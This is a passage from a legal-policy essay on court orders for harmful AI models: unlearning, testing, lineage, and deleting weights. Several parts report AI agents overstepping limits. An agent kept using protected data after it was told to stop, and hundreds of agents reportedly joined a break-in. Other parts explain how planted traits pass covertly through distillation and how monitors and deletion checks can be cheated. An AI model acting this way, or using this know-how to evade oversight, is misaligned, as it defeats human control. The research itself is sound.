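Retraining can fix harm in use only when the developer can identify the data behind it. *Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence that this sometimes works. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out training documents that might teach a model about biological weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, including many harmless ones. The resulting models scored much lower than unfiltered models on tests of the dangerous topics and about the same on unrelated tests. A two-stage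 version of the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. If retraining costs $60 million, filtering would add roughly half a million dollars.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, and no defence in the study withstood hostile retraining combined with supplied information. A court that orders retraining on filtered data should probably also require a filter on the deployed model, at least if the model can search the web.

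These models were small, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. Other harms may be much harder to trace to particular documents. A developer can search for texts about dangerous viruses, but it's hard to say which texts led a chatbot to encourage a lonely teenager to depend on it.

### Training in parts that a developer can drop

In sharded training, a developer splits its data into separate groups, called shards, and trains a model on each. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) describes a basic version called SISA, in which the models vote on the answer. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

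The photo-search company from the previous section faced a $15 million retraining bill because 5% of its photos came from a broker. If it had trained a separate part of the model on each of twenty equal shards and put all the broker's photos in one shard, it could have retrained the affected part for about $750,000, or dropped it for almost nothing. If it had scattered the broker's photos at random, all twenty shards would contain some, and retraining would still cost $15 million.

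Achille and colleagues report that, in tests on image classification, sharding can reduce the retraining needed to remove one item to 0.3% of a full retraining. Sharding also lowers accuracy, because a model trained on a small shard learns less, and running many models at once can slow the system down. Grouping data by subject would make it easy to drop a subject, but each model would then learn little about other subjects.

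Newer language models have reduced this problem. *FlexOlmo* (2025) combines a general model with parts trained separately on mathematics and code. It outperformed OLMo-2, a conventional model trained with the same amount of computing power, especially on mathematics and code. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that training a part on one subject alone badly damaged its general abilities, but mixing in general data largely prevented this. *EMO* (2026) lets the divisions emerge during training, on the ground that subjects chosen in advance limit performance. This may produce a better model, but would probably make it harder to promise a court that only one part had learned from a particular dataset.

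A court can't impose this design on an existing model because, as Bogen and colleagues note, a developer can't convert a model already trained in the ordinary way, such as Llama 3 405B. The court could require the design for the replacement model, which makes most sense when the developer expects more disputes over the same supplier's data. The design would help less with a hiring model that learned to discriminate from nearly all of its training data.

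### How approximate unlearning works

Approximate unlearning is meant to get the result of retraining with less computation. The simplest method runs training in reverse on the data to be forgotten, so that the model predicts it worse. Many methods alternate this with ordinary training on other data, to limit the damage to what else the model has learned.

The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. Yoon and colleagues complain that researchers often check only whether the model still gives the forgotten answers, a test that a model can pass by refusing to answer. They imagine a developer that trained a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission. The model might stop repeating those solutions but remain better at mathematics because of them. In a case about dangerous abilities, the remaining ability may matter more than any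 particular answer.

### Whether unlearning lasts

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that people can often recover knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested Yi-6B, a language model with about six billion weights. The researchers made it unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, measured its accuracy on that material and on material it was supposed to keep, then briefly trained it again. The table shows results for one of the simplest unlearning methods and for a more selective one that changes only the most influential weights.

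| Stage | Simple method, material to forget | Simple method, material to keep | Selective method, material to forget | Selective method, material to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| After repeated unlearning | 16.8% | 14.4% | 27.8% | 51.4% |
| After brief retraining | 80.8% | 65.2% | 31.5% | 53.5% |

The simple method seemed to erase the material, but it also nearly wrecked the rest of the model, and brief retraining then restored everything. The selective method's erasure survived retraining much better, but its test was easier because the model was retrained only on unrelated data, while the simple method's model was retrained on the forgotten material itself. Xu and colleagues call the selective method's result only "seemingly irreversible".

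In tests on Llama 2, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also found that models treated with several standard unlearning methods quickly recovered what they had unlearned. Its own method resisted this recovery better but still fell short of retraining from scratch. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which unlearned models still leaked forgotten information.

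The risk that retraining will reverse unlearning depends on who has the weights. Customers of a hosted model generally can't retrain it as they like, so unlearning may still protect them. It gives little assurance about a model that people can download or steal.

Checking whether a model has unlearned something is also difficult. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned small language models on known documents and then tried to make the models unlearn some of them. A common test measures how well forgotten documents can be told apart from documents the model never saw, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlearning can reach that score by ruining the model. At four of seven strengths, one method scored near 0.5 on average, but the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose at least twelvefold on the documents it should have kept.

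Gulati and Wunder therefore also required the model to change mainly on the forgotten documents and to keep its other abilities. In the comparison where the test was valid, exact retraining passed every time, and none of the unlearning settings they tried did. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the documents came from fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to larger models or to data from the original training.

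The test can also fail a company that has properly deleted the data. On a set of books, a model retrained without the forgotten ones scored 0.257, which looked like a failure to delete because the comparison books came from a different group. When Gulati and Wunder used similar books for comparison, the score rose to 0.523. A court should require any such test to be tried first on a model known never to have learned the data.

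*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compared eleven unlearning methods on whether each forgot the data, kept the model's other abilities, hid from outsiders what it had removed, and let the developer show that the removal had happened. No method met all four criteria, and ten of the eleven failed to keep the other abilities.

Their own addition improved most of the scores, but it leaves the original weights in use. The original model drafts each answer, and a second step rejects drafts that seem to draw on the data it was meant to forget. This kind of filter could be a good way to suppress harmful answers, but it would not satisfy an order to remove what the model had learned.

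*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists machine unlearning as an unsolved problem, and the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that most methods still trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. For now, a court should treat unlearning as suppression unless the developer can show that the result matches a retrained model.

### Testing for a rare failure

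Any repair must be tested, and testing for rare harms takes a surprising number of trials. Suppose a repaired model still fails once in every 1,000 uses. Its chance of getting through 1,000 independent trials without a failure is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so passing them all is weak evidence that the failure rate is any lower. The chance of passing 3,000 trials is only about 5%, so if the model passes that many, the court can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

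Under the statistical rule of three, if a model has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the developer would therefore need about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. The court should fix the number of trials and the permitted failures beforehand, because a company that can keep restarting the test will eventually get a clean run. A strict test will also reject some good repairs. A model that fails only once in 10,000 uses has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

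The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. A court would learn little more from three thousand slight rewordings of thirty questions than from the thirty questions themselves.

For the chatbot that gravely harms someone once in every 100 million conversations, the rule would require 300 million clean trials just to show that the repaired version is any better. Testing only risky conversations reduces the number of trials needed. If all 100 cases a year arise among a million conversations with people in crisis, the failure rate in those conversations is 1 in 10,000. A safeguard that prevents 80% of the harm would reduce the rate to 1 in 50,000, which would take at least 150,000 clean trials to confirm. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each transcript, the review would take 25,000 hours.

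A more practical test uses hard cases on which the old model often fails. If the old model fails 100 of 500 of these cases and the repaired model fails 20, the repair has clearly made a large difference on them. This result doesn't prove an 80% reduction among ordinary users, who may run into failures the testers didn't think of. But a court could reasonably let the repaired model back into use on that evidence if someone keeps monitoring the model.

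### Supervised return to service

The court can let a repaired model return in stages, with someone checking its work and a clear rule for stopping it again. This suits the hospital's triage tool well. At 400 letters a week, a nurse who checks every letter would see 3,200 in eight weeks. At its old error rate of 1%, the tool would make about 32 mistakes in that time, and finding none would put the error rate below roughly 1 in 1,000. The nurse can correct any mistake the same day, so no patient has to wait longer in the meantime.

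A court would learn almost nothing about the chatbot from the same approach. If the chatbot returned to 1% of its usual traffic for a month, it would have about 8 million conversations, and even the unrepaired version would probably harm nobody. The court would have to rely on the hard-case tests and a search for near misses, such as conversations in which the chatbot discouraged someone from seeing a doctor. The court should also name an independent reviewer, since the developer would otherwise be looking for evidence against its own product.

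### Matching the order to the harm

The table gives a starting point for each kind of harm. If a sign in the last column appears, the court should suspend or withdraw the model while it considers a harsher order.

| Kind of harm | Least severe order likely to stop it | Signs that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's own instructions cause the errors | Make the customer correct them and check the results | The same errors appear at customers with different instructions |
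| The model is harmful in one use or for one group, such as children | Ban that use or group | The company can't identify the users, or the use continues through resellers |
| A hosted model gives recognizably dangerous answers | Add a filter and train the model to refuse | People keep finding ways around it, or it blocks too many harmless requests |
| A general chatbot does rare but grave harm | Add a safeguard, test it on hard cases and supervise its return | Near misses don't become rarer, or the developer can't produce its test records |
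| A small, identifiable set of unlawful data went into the model | Drop or retrain the part that used it; otherwise retrain the model if the cost is proportionate | The model still reproduces the data, or a valid test can tell it from a model that never saw them |
| The weights contain dangerous knowledge and outsiders may get them | Withdraw the model and retrain without the relevant data | The new model quickly regains the knowledge, or uses dangerous material that people supply |
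| The model does harm in nearly every use, like the biased hiring screener | Withdraw it; consider deletion if it has no lawful use | The company offers it again under another name |

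## Deciding which copies and descendants the order covers

A company that has to withdraw a harmful model may hold a dozen versions of it, and other people may have built hundreds more. If the order covers only one file, the company can deploy a nearly identical version the next day, but an order covering every related version will take harmless models away from people who had no part in the case.

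### How models descend from one another

Developers often adapt an existing model, usually called the base model, because training a large one from scratch costs so much. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) point out in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that the company that adapts a base model need not be the one that trained it.

| Relative | How someone makes it | What it shares with the base model |
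|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Copy the file | All the weights |
| Compressed copy | Round the weights so that they take up less space (quantization) | Nearly the same weights, though most of the numbers differ slightly |
| Fine-tune | Train the base model further on new data | Most of what the base model learned |
| Adapter | Train a small add-on and leave the base weights alone | The base weights, which the adapter needs in order to work |
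| Merge | Average the weights of several models, or fit parts of them together | Some of the weights, or a blend of them |
| Distilled model | Train another model on the base model's outputs | Some behavior, but not necessarily any weights |
| Model trained on synthetic data | Mix text generated by the base model into other training data | Perhaps some behavior, but not necessarily any weights |
| Sibling | Train a separate model on the same data | Only the data |

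These families can be large. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants, in a family spanning five generations. Eighteen came directly from the base model, and thirteen of those were compressed copies. The other 128 came through two fine-tunes, so an order limited to the base model's direct descendants would have missed 88% of them. Merges were much rarer than the other kinds of descendant.

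The map depends on what people declared when they uploaded their models, and it leaves out private models. The records also get worse from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's description was on average about twice as long as its offspring's. About 15% of the parent-offspring pairs they checked had different licences, and the offspring's terms tended to be looser. A warning or restriction on a base model may therefore never reach someone using its great-grandchild.

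### Whether descendants share the harm

A compressed copy usually behaves much like the original. A fine-tune starts with everything the base model learned, but further training can weaken a harmful behavior or bring back one the developer suppressed. A distilled model may have none of the base model's weights, but if it learns from answers with wrong drug doses, it will probably give wrong doses too.

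Traits can also pass through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats much of it. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favorite animal far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

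But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all the student's weights instead of using an adapter. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the student. In one test, training raised the share of a model's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the share was only 12.9% when the researchers left out the instructions the model had seen during training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect was typically absent when all the weights could change freely. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports a stronger method of biasing the teacher that works without an adapter.

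The most worrying results for a court come from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They instructed a teacher model to behave maliciously and trained student models only on its number lists. Students trained on an ordinary teacher's lists gave unsafe answers 2.0% of the time. The rate was 10.7% for students trained on 10,000 examples from the malicious teacher and 33.7% for those trained on 40,000. The students' tendency to refuse openly harmful requests hardly changed, so a test that used only such requests could have missed the problem.

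Traits pass most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). Dong and colleagues also found transfer between different model families, but it was mostly weaker and less regular. Researchers deliberately planted the traits in all of these experiments, so the results don't show how often ordinary distillation passes on a hidden fault. They do show that a developer can't clear a distilled model just by reading its training data, and that someone has to test the model itself.

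Models trained on the same data can share a fault even if neither descends from the other. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes datasets built to produce particular behaviors in one small language model. When the researchers trained five other models on them, 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five. An effect counted if it was statistically detectable, so some may have been small. Still, if a base model's fault comes from its data, there is good reason to suspect other models trained on that data.

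### Testing for descent

A company may deny that its model comes from the one in the case, or may not know. If an expert can examine both models' weights, the evidence of whether they are related can be very strong. Training normally starts from random numbers, and even long fine-tuning leaves traces of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether two models started from separate random numbers. Across all 210 pairs among 21 public models, the test correctly identified every related pair. A second version is designed to work even when someone has tried to disguise a model's origin. It can also pick out which parts of two models are related, which would help when a model was made by merging others.

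Comparing weights won't identify every related model. A distilled model or a sibling that was trained from its own random starting weights would look unrelated to the original model.

An expert who can only send questions to a model can compare its outputs with those of the alleged parent. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give both models the same random fragments of text and count how often they choose the same next word or piece of a word. They then repeat the comparison between the suspect and control models that are not its ancestors. If the suspect matched the alleged parent on 520 of 1,000 fragments and the most similar control on 430, the gap would be far too large to be chance, while a gap between 440 and 430 could easily be chance.

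Across more than 600 models, the test detected 80% to 90% of the real descendants, and 90% to 95% of its findings of descent were correct. When the researchers named the suspected parent in advance, as a court would, almost all of its findings of descent were correct.

Those figures could still mislead a regulator that screens a whole website, because most of the models in the larger test collection were real descendants. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 models descend from the harmful one. A test that detects 85% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 200 of the others would flag 85 descendants and about 50 unrelated models. More than a third of the notices would go to owners of unrelated models.

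The results also depend heavily on the choice of controls. In the more varied of the two collections, using only four randomly chosen controls cut the share of correct findings to below 10%. Nikolić and colleagues did not test cases where a developer had tried to hide a model's origin, and they warn that two medical models built independently from similar data may look related. A positive result is a good reason to demand training records, but by itself it is a weak basis for deleting a third party's model.

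Working out a model's whole family tree is harder still. The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model in the tree is available, which won't be true if a company has deleted or hidden an intermediate version.

### Seven models and four rules

Suppose, using invented figures, that a base model gives dangerous advice about drug doses. Investigators put the same 1,000 questions to the base model and six related models. Comparable models give about five dangerous answers, and the court treats a model as harmful if it gives more than ten.

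| Model | Holder | Dangerous answers per 1,000 | Value to the holder | Share of value from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer | 60 | $100 million | 100% |
| Compressed copy | Phone maker | 58 | $10 million | 100% |
| Fine-tune for pharmacy questions | Pharmacy chain | 70 | $5 million | 80% |
| Fine-tune for checking contracts | Law firm | 2 | $4 million | 75% |
| Merge for writing code | University | 3 | $6 million | 10% |
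| Distilled model for tutoring | Start-up | 40 | $8 million | 60% |
| Sibling | Rival developer | 55 | $50 million | 0% |

The court could define the order's scope in at least four ways.

| Models covered | Which ones that catches | Harmful models it misses | Loss to holders of harmless models | Total loss to holders other than the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the same weights, including compressed copies | Base model and compressed copy | Pharmacy fine-tune, distilled model, sibling | $0 | $10 million |
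| Those with any descent from the base model | All except the sibling | Sibling | $10 million | $33 million |
| The base model and descendants that show the harm | Base model, compressed copy, pharmacy fine-tune, distilled model | Sibling | $0 | $23 million |
| Those whose value comes mainly from the base model | Base model, compressed copy, both fine-tunes, distilled model | Sibling | $4 million | $27 million |

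An order that covers only identical weights is too easy to escape, because the developer could fine-tune the model for an afternoon and offer the result as a new one. If the order doesn't mention compression, even the phone maker's compressed copy might fall outside it, since rounding has changed most of the weights.

An order that covers every descendant solves that problem, and the court only has to establish where each model came from. But it would cost the law firm and the university $10 million between them without preventing any dangerous advice. Such a broad order makes more sense as a short suspension while somebody tests the descendants, and mainly for models the developer controls.

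For use-based orders, covering descendants that show the harm is the best of the four options, because it includes every harmful descendant and spares the harmless ones. The main weakness is that a test can miss a fault, so the law firm and anyone else using a repaired model should have to repeat the test after any major change. The phone maker, the pharmacy chain and the start-up would also lose $23 million through no fault of their own. The start-up might keep its tutoring model by adding a filter, since few pupils ask about drug doses. The pharmacy chain would find it harder to argue for a filter, because nearly all its customers' questions are about doses.

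The value rule is better suited to data-based orders, where the court wants to stop someone from profiting from unlawful material. In this case, it would take away a safe contract checker. It could also miss a dangerous merged model that got only a tenth of its value from the base model, if that tenth included the advice about doses.

None of the four rules covers the sibling, although it is almost as dangerous as the base model. Under the harm rule, adding it would raise other holders' losses from $23 million to $73 million. Including it may well be justified, but the rival developer should first have a chance to challenge the test results and try a repair. A regulator could open a separate case using the same questions.

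The other holders present a similar difficulty. An American injunction generally binds the parties, people who work for them, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, so an order against the developer would not automatically stop the pharmacy chain from using its own copy. The court could make the developer identify and warn everyone it knows has a version. To compel the pharmacy chain to withdraw its copy, though, the court would need to bring the chain into the case or leave the matter to a regulator.

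### "In whole or in part"

The FTC's deletion orders mostly covered models derived "in whole or in part" from unlawful data. In the example, that wording could cover more models than any of the four rules. Suppose the fault came from an unlawfully obtained set of dosing tables that made up 5% of the training data. The order would cover the sibling because its developer used the same tables. It would also cover the university's merge, even though the tables account for only 0.5% of it by a crude count (5% of the tenth that came from the base model).

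The phrase does prevent a wrongdoer from keeping a renamed fine-tune or arguing for years about percentages. That is useful against the company that broke the law, but applying the phrase to a university that had never heard of the dosing tables is much harder to defend. The phrase also leaves unclear whether a distilled model is "derived" from data it was not trained on. A court that wants to include distilled models should say so explicitly, and it could reasonably use broader wording for the developer's own models than for anyone else's.

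### Presuming that descendants are tainted

Because a model's descent is hard to trace, one proposal would shift the burden of proof in copyright cases. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* considers a developer that trains one model on pirated books, removes obvious copies from that model's outputs, and trains a second model on the rest. The second model may depend heavily on the books without ever reproducing a recognizable passage, so an author would struggle to prove a copyright claim.

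The proposal borrows from the American rule that prosecutors generally can't use evidence that police found through an illegal search. It works in four steps:

1. A court decides that the training of the first model infringed copyright and was not fair use.
2. The author shows that a later model is "principally derived" from the first. Starting from its weights, merging them or distilling the model would be enough, and so would training on a substantial amount of its output.
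3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to prove otherwise.
4. The developer can show that the model has an independent, lawful history, or that retraining or effective unlearning has removed the taint. If it can't, the court chooses a remedy.

The best argument for the presumption is that developers have the evidence. They can produce licences, lists of training data and records of which checkpoint came from which. Patent law has a similar presumption for products that may have been made by a patented process. Once the patent owner makes an initial showing, the manufacturer may have to prove that it used a different process.

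Copyright law doesn't have such a rule. The legal scholar Mark Lemley has warned that a strict version could punish valuable products that don't infringe anything. He would consider the wrongdoer's state of mind, how easy the infringement was to detect, and how much the later product added. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* rejects that approach for chains of AI models, partly because measuring each contribution would be too speculative. But a rough estimate may be enough for deciding which models an order covers, as it is in Wilf-Townsend's test.

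Critics also worry that large companies will find it easier than small ones to keep the necessary records. The article replies that developers could repair individual parts of a model and that standard certificates for clean data would lower the cost. These measures may help companies starting now, but they won't help the law firm in the example, which can't show an independent history because it knows its contract checker came from the base model. Retraining from scratch could cost more than the model is worth. The firm may also have had no chance to contest the original finding of infringement, because it wasn't a party to that case. A royalty would be fairer than deletion.

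A similar presumption would work better for harm in use. Once a court had found the base model dangerous, it could presume that close descendants were dangerous too, and let their holders rebut the presumption by testing the models. The law firm could test its model with the investigators' 1,000 questions, without having to reconstruct the history of somebody else's training data.

### When the weights are already public

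An order can bind a developer that has published its model's weights, but it can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded. Microsoft released a language model called WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and quickly took it down because nobody had run the required toxicity tests, but people had already downloaded and reshared it. Microsoft also couldn't cancel their permission to use the model because it had released it under a standard open-source licence, as Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues explain in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (2024).

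Under one proposal, licences would let a developer add restrictions, require users to switch to a newer version, or withdraw permission to use the model. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat users alike and give them time to comply. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on notice of the change. In one example, a model for preventing workplace accidents turns out to be useful for mass surveillance because it can analyze how people walk. The developer bans that use and gives everyone 30 days to stop.

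If a harmful model had such a licence, a court could order the developer to use these powers. Gagnon and colleagues accept that licence files alone probably wouldn't make every downstream user comply. The change would most affect businesses, which have lawyers and want to protect their reputations, and would have very little effect on someone who wants the model for a crime.

How much an order can achieve therefore depends on who does the harm. Suppose people have downloaded a faulty triage model 50,000 times, but 20 hospital suppliers account for 90% of its use on patients. Orders against those 20 suppliers would prevent most of the harm, even though 49,980 copies would remain. If the danger is that the model helps people make poisons, the same orders would achieve much less, because a malicious user needs only one copy. Ordering hosting sites to remove the files would at least make them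 harder to find, and a court could also require the developer to stop publishing updates and offer a safer version.

### Whether liability should follow the model

Under Roman law, liability followed a slave to his buyer. A similar rule for AI models would stop a developer from escaping an order by selling the weights just before judgment, but it would work badly for compensation.

Suppose a model has caused $10 million of harm, and its developer sells the weights for $30 million. If liability for the harm passed to the buyer, the victims would have to sue a company that had harmed nobody, while the developer kept the $30 million. If the developer had instead published the weights and 1,000 businesses had downloaded them, making each one liable for the full $10 million would create $10 billion of claims for a $10 million loss.

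It would be better to treat the duty to pay damages separately from the ban on using the model. Whoever ran the model when it caused the harm should still owe damages after selling it, unless the sale was a sham or the buyer agreed to take on the debt. The ban should apply to a buyer who knew about the case or had good reason to ask. Someone who acquired a copy innocently should receive a warning and a chance to test or repair it. If they ignore the warning and keep running the copy, they should be fully liable for any harm it causes.

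## Carrying out the order and checking that the model is gone

A court can define exactly which copies of a model its order covers and still not know where they are. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or half a terabyte when compressed to 4 bits. Either version fits on a portable drive, and the smaller one takes about seven minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

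An inspector can show that a particular drive no longer holds the model's weights, but can't rule out a copy elsewhere. So a court can get good evidence about the copies it knows of, but its main option against hidden copies is to make them risky to keep and hard to use.

### The steps in order

| Step | What the developer does | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze changes | Pauses automatic deletion, further training and new copying | Routine clean-up programs can destroy evidence within hours |
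| List copies and hosts | Lists every checkpoint, backup and compressed copy, and every machine or outside company that holds one | Nobody will erase a copy that isn't on the list |
| Preserve evidence | Sets aside one working copy, with its logs, filters and instructions | Nobody can undo the erasure |
| Stop the service and running agents | Shuts down the hosted model and every program that acts through it | An agent can go on working after customers lose access |
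| Revoke access | Cancels passwords, access keys and cloud permissions | A person or a program could otherwise restart the model |
| Erase | Destroys the weights, including backups | Until then, the developer can restore the model |
| Certify | Signs a record for each device | Somebody becomes answerable for a false statement |
| Audit | Lets an outsider check the list and the erasures | The developer may have missed or hidden a copy |
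| Watch for reappearance | Reports any copy that turns up, while an outsider tests suspicious models | A copy may surface years later |

If the model is hurting people, the shutdown should come first, because a full list can take weeks.

The list of copies is the weakest point. Suppose a large developer has 300 copies of a model, counting checkpoints, backups, and the copies on serving machines and in researchers' experiments. If its staff have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of finding all 300. Even at 99.9% per copy, the chance of finding them all is only about 74%. The staff should therefore check their list against records made for other purposes, such as cloud bills and logs of large file transfers.

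### When the agents keep running

A trade-secret case in California shows how a shutdown can go wrong. Capconvert, a search-marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown and his new company, Signyl, alleging that he had used Capconvert's confidential information to develop Signyl's models. The court issued a temporary order barring Brown and Signyl from using any bots or AI agents developed, trained or prompted with that information.

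According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), Brown then told his agent to "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS" (its scheduled jobs). The agent kept using Capconvert's data. Brown blamed a "background process remaining alive" and argued that he hadn't used anything himself.

On July 28, 2026, a magistrate judge found that Brown and Signyl had violated the order. Brown had a duty to stop using any agent that had worked with the data, so it was no defense that the agent had acted after he told it to stop. He also argued that he was a layman, but nothing in the record suggested that he had asked an expert whether his method would work. The judge ordered the defendants to show why the court should not hold them in contempt for resisting a forensic examination of one of Brown's devices.

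The agents' own accounts did little to establish what had happened. *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a document from earlier in the case, apparently a prompt, telling an agent that it had broken "the most important rule you have" in February. Another bot reportedly disputed that anything had accessed the files. Logs from the systems that held the files would be better evidence than either.

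Brown's mistake was to rely on the agent to carry out the shutdown. It would have been safer to cancel its passwords, remove the scheduled jobs from the machine directly, and check the logs for activity a day later. Large developers can also lose track of their agents. Perez recounts that around 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and that OpenAI traced the attack to them four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Perez therefore wants authorities to have an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level, which could mean an order to the cloud company whose machines the agents run on.

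### Erasing the known copies

The US standards agency NIST publishes a guide to erasing storage devices, SP 800-88. Its latest revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), distinguishes three levels of erasure. "Clearing" a drive overwrites everything an ordinary user can reach. "Purging" it makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, and usually leaves the drive reusable. "Destroying" it makes recovery equally infeasible and also makes the drive unusable, for example by melting it.

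Clearing is too weak for an order about weights. In the guide's July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical space, of which the user can see only 900. Overwriting the visible part could leave 124 gigabytes untouched, about a quarter of the compressed trillion-weight model. That fragment would probably be of little use, but purging the drive removes the doubt. The draft also warns against shredding drives that held sensitive data, because modern drives store so much in a small space.

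Purging is harder in the cloud, where the developer can't reach the physical drives and other customers may have data on them. Cryptographic erasure may be the only practical method. The system encrypts the weights before storing them, and destroying the key makes the files unreadable in a fraction of a second. This works only if the weights were never stored on that system unencrypted and every copy of the key is gone, including backups. It doesn't affect a copy that somebody decrypted and saved elsewhere.

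The court's order should name the standard the developer must follow, because an order just to "follow SP 800-88" would let the developer choose its own method. NIST (2025) explains that the final version of SP 800-88, released that September, replaced most of its own instructions on technique with a recommendation to follow IEEE 2883 (an engineering standard), National Security Agency specifications, or the organisation's own specifications.

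The guide includes a sample certificate. A certificate that gives a drive's serial number and the erasure method is good evidence that that particular drive was erased. But Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation already knows where its information is, and they warn that an organisation that doesn't know will probably lose control of some of it.

### Making a machine prove that it has overwritten its memory

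A certificate depends on the honesty of whoever signs it. Computer scientists have designed protocols that rely on a calculation instead. In the simplest, from 2010, an inspector's computer sends a device as much random data as its memory can hold. The device must then return an answer that it can calculate only if it has stored all the data. This leaves no room for anything else, so a correct answer shows that the old contents are gone.

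*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three small devices, none with more than 440 kilobytes of memory. It found them practical, although they could take several seconds on slow devices. Using such a protocol to fill a server's 100 terabytes of storage over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 22 hours, so size alone doesn't rule the method out.

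The bigger problem is that a device can easily cheat most of these protocols by getting another machine to calculate the answer, as Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. Their own protocols allow for an outside helper, provided that communication with it is fairly slow, and check this by timing the replies. In one setting, with 71 timed exchanges and 8 kilobytes of memory, they calculate that such a protocol guarantees the erasure of 90% of the memory, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance that a cheating device passes.

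Machines in a data centre are metres apart and share very fast connections, so an inspector would have to unplug the server from the network before running the test. Even then, the test would not detect copies made before the inspector arrived. These protocols also aren't designed to prevent forensic recovery, because their purpose is to remove malware from cheap devices rather than destroy secrets.

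Hardware attestation, in which a chip provides evidence of what it is running, would be more convenient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a protected area of a chip that calculates a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the file does. An inspector could use the hash to confirm that a machine was running an approved replacement and not the banned model. The paper estimated that the technology was one to four years away from being ready for everyday use.

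In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about current chips. They report that even high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 have no sealed log of what they have run, that someone who controls the host computer can reset or forge the usage counters, and that researchers have repeatedly broken chips' protected areas. They tested a workaround that uses access speed to tell whether data is in a chip's own memory or elsewhere. An inspector might use it to check that a chip's memory is full of harmless data, leaving no room for a model. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indicators rather than proof, and the method would cover only chips the inspector knows about.

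### Finding copies that nobody listed

Sworn statements are easy to obtain and put the signer at risk of prosecution for lying, but they can't be more reliable than the signer's knowledge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says developers' unverified reports of their own test results provide "very little confidence", and an unverified report of deletion deserves about the same. In the Everalbum case, nearly all the public evidence of compliance came from the company. A statement is better evidence if the engineer who ran the search signs it alongside an executive and says which systems they could not check.

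Outside auditors help if they don't depend on the developer's list. If each inspection had a 30% chance of finding a hidden copy, five independent inspections would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5). But if all five auditors work from a list that leaves out the server holding the copy, they will probably all miss it. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), a mathematical model of audits for unlearning, makes the same point about repeated tests of one model, which may add little because their errors are correlated. Auditors should therefore be able to see bills and transfer logs and interview staff in private.

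Whistleblowers can reveal copies that don't appear in any record. If each person who knows about a hidden copy has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, a secret shared by 20 people has a 64% chance of coming out that year. With only two people, the chance is just under 10%. Protecting whistleblowers is therefore a good defence against a company-wide scheme, but it is unlikely to expose an engineer who keeps a copy on a drive at home.

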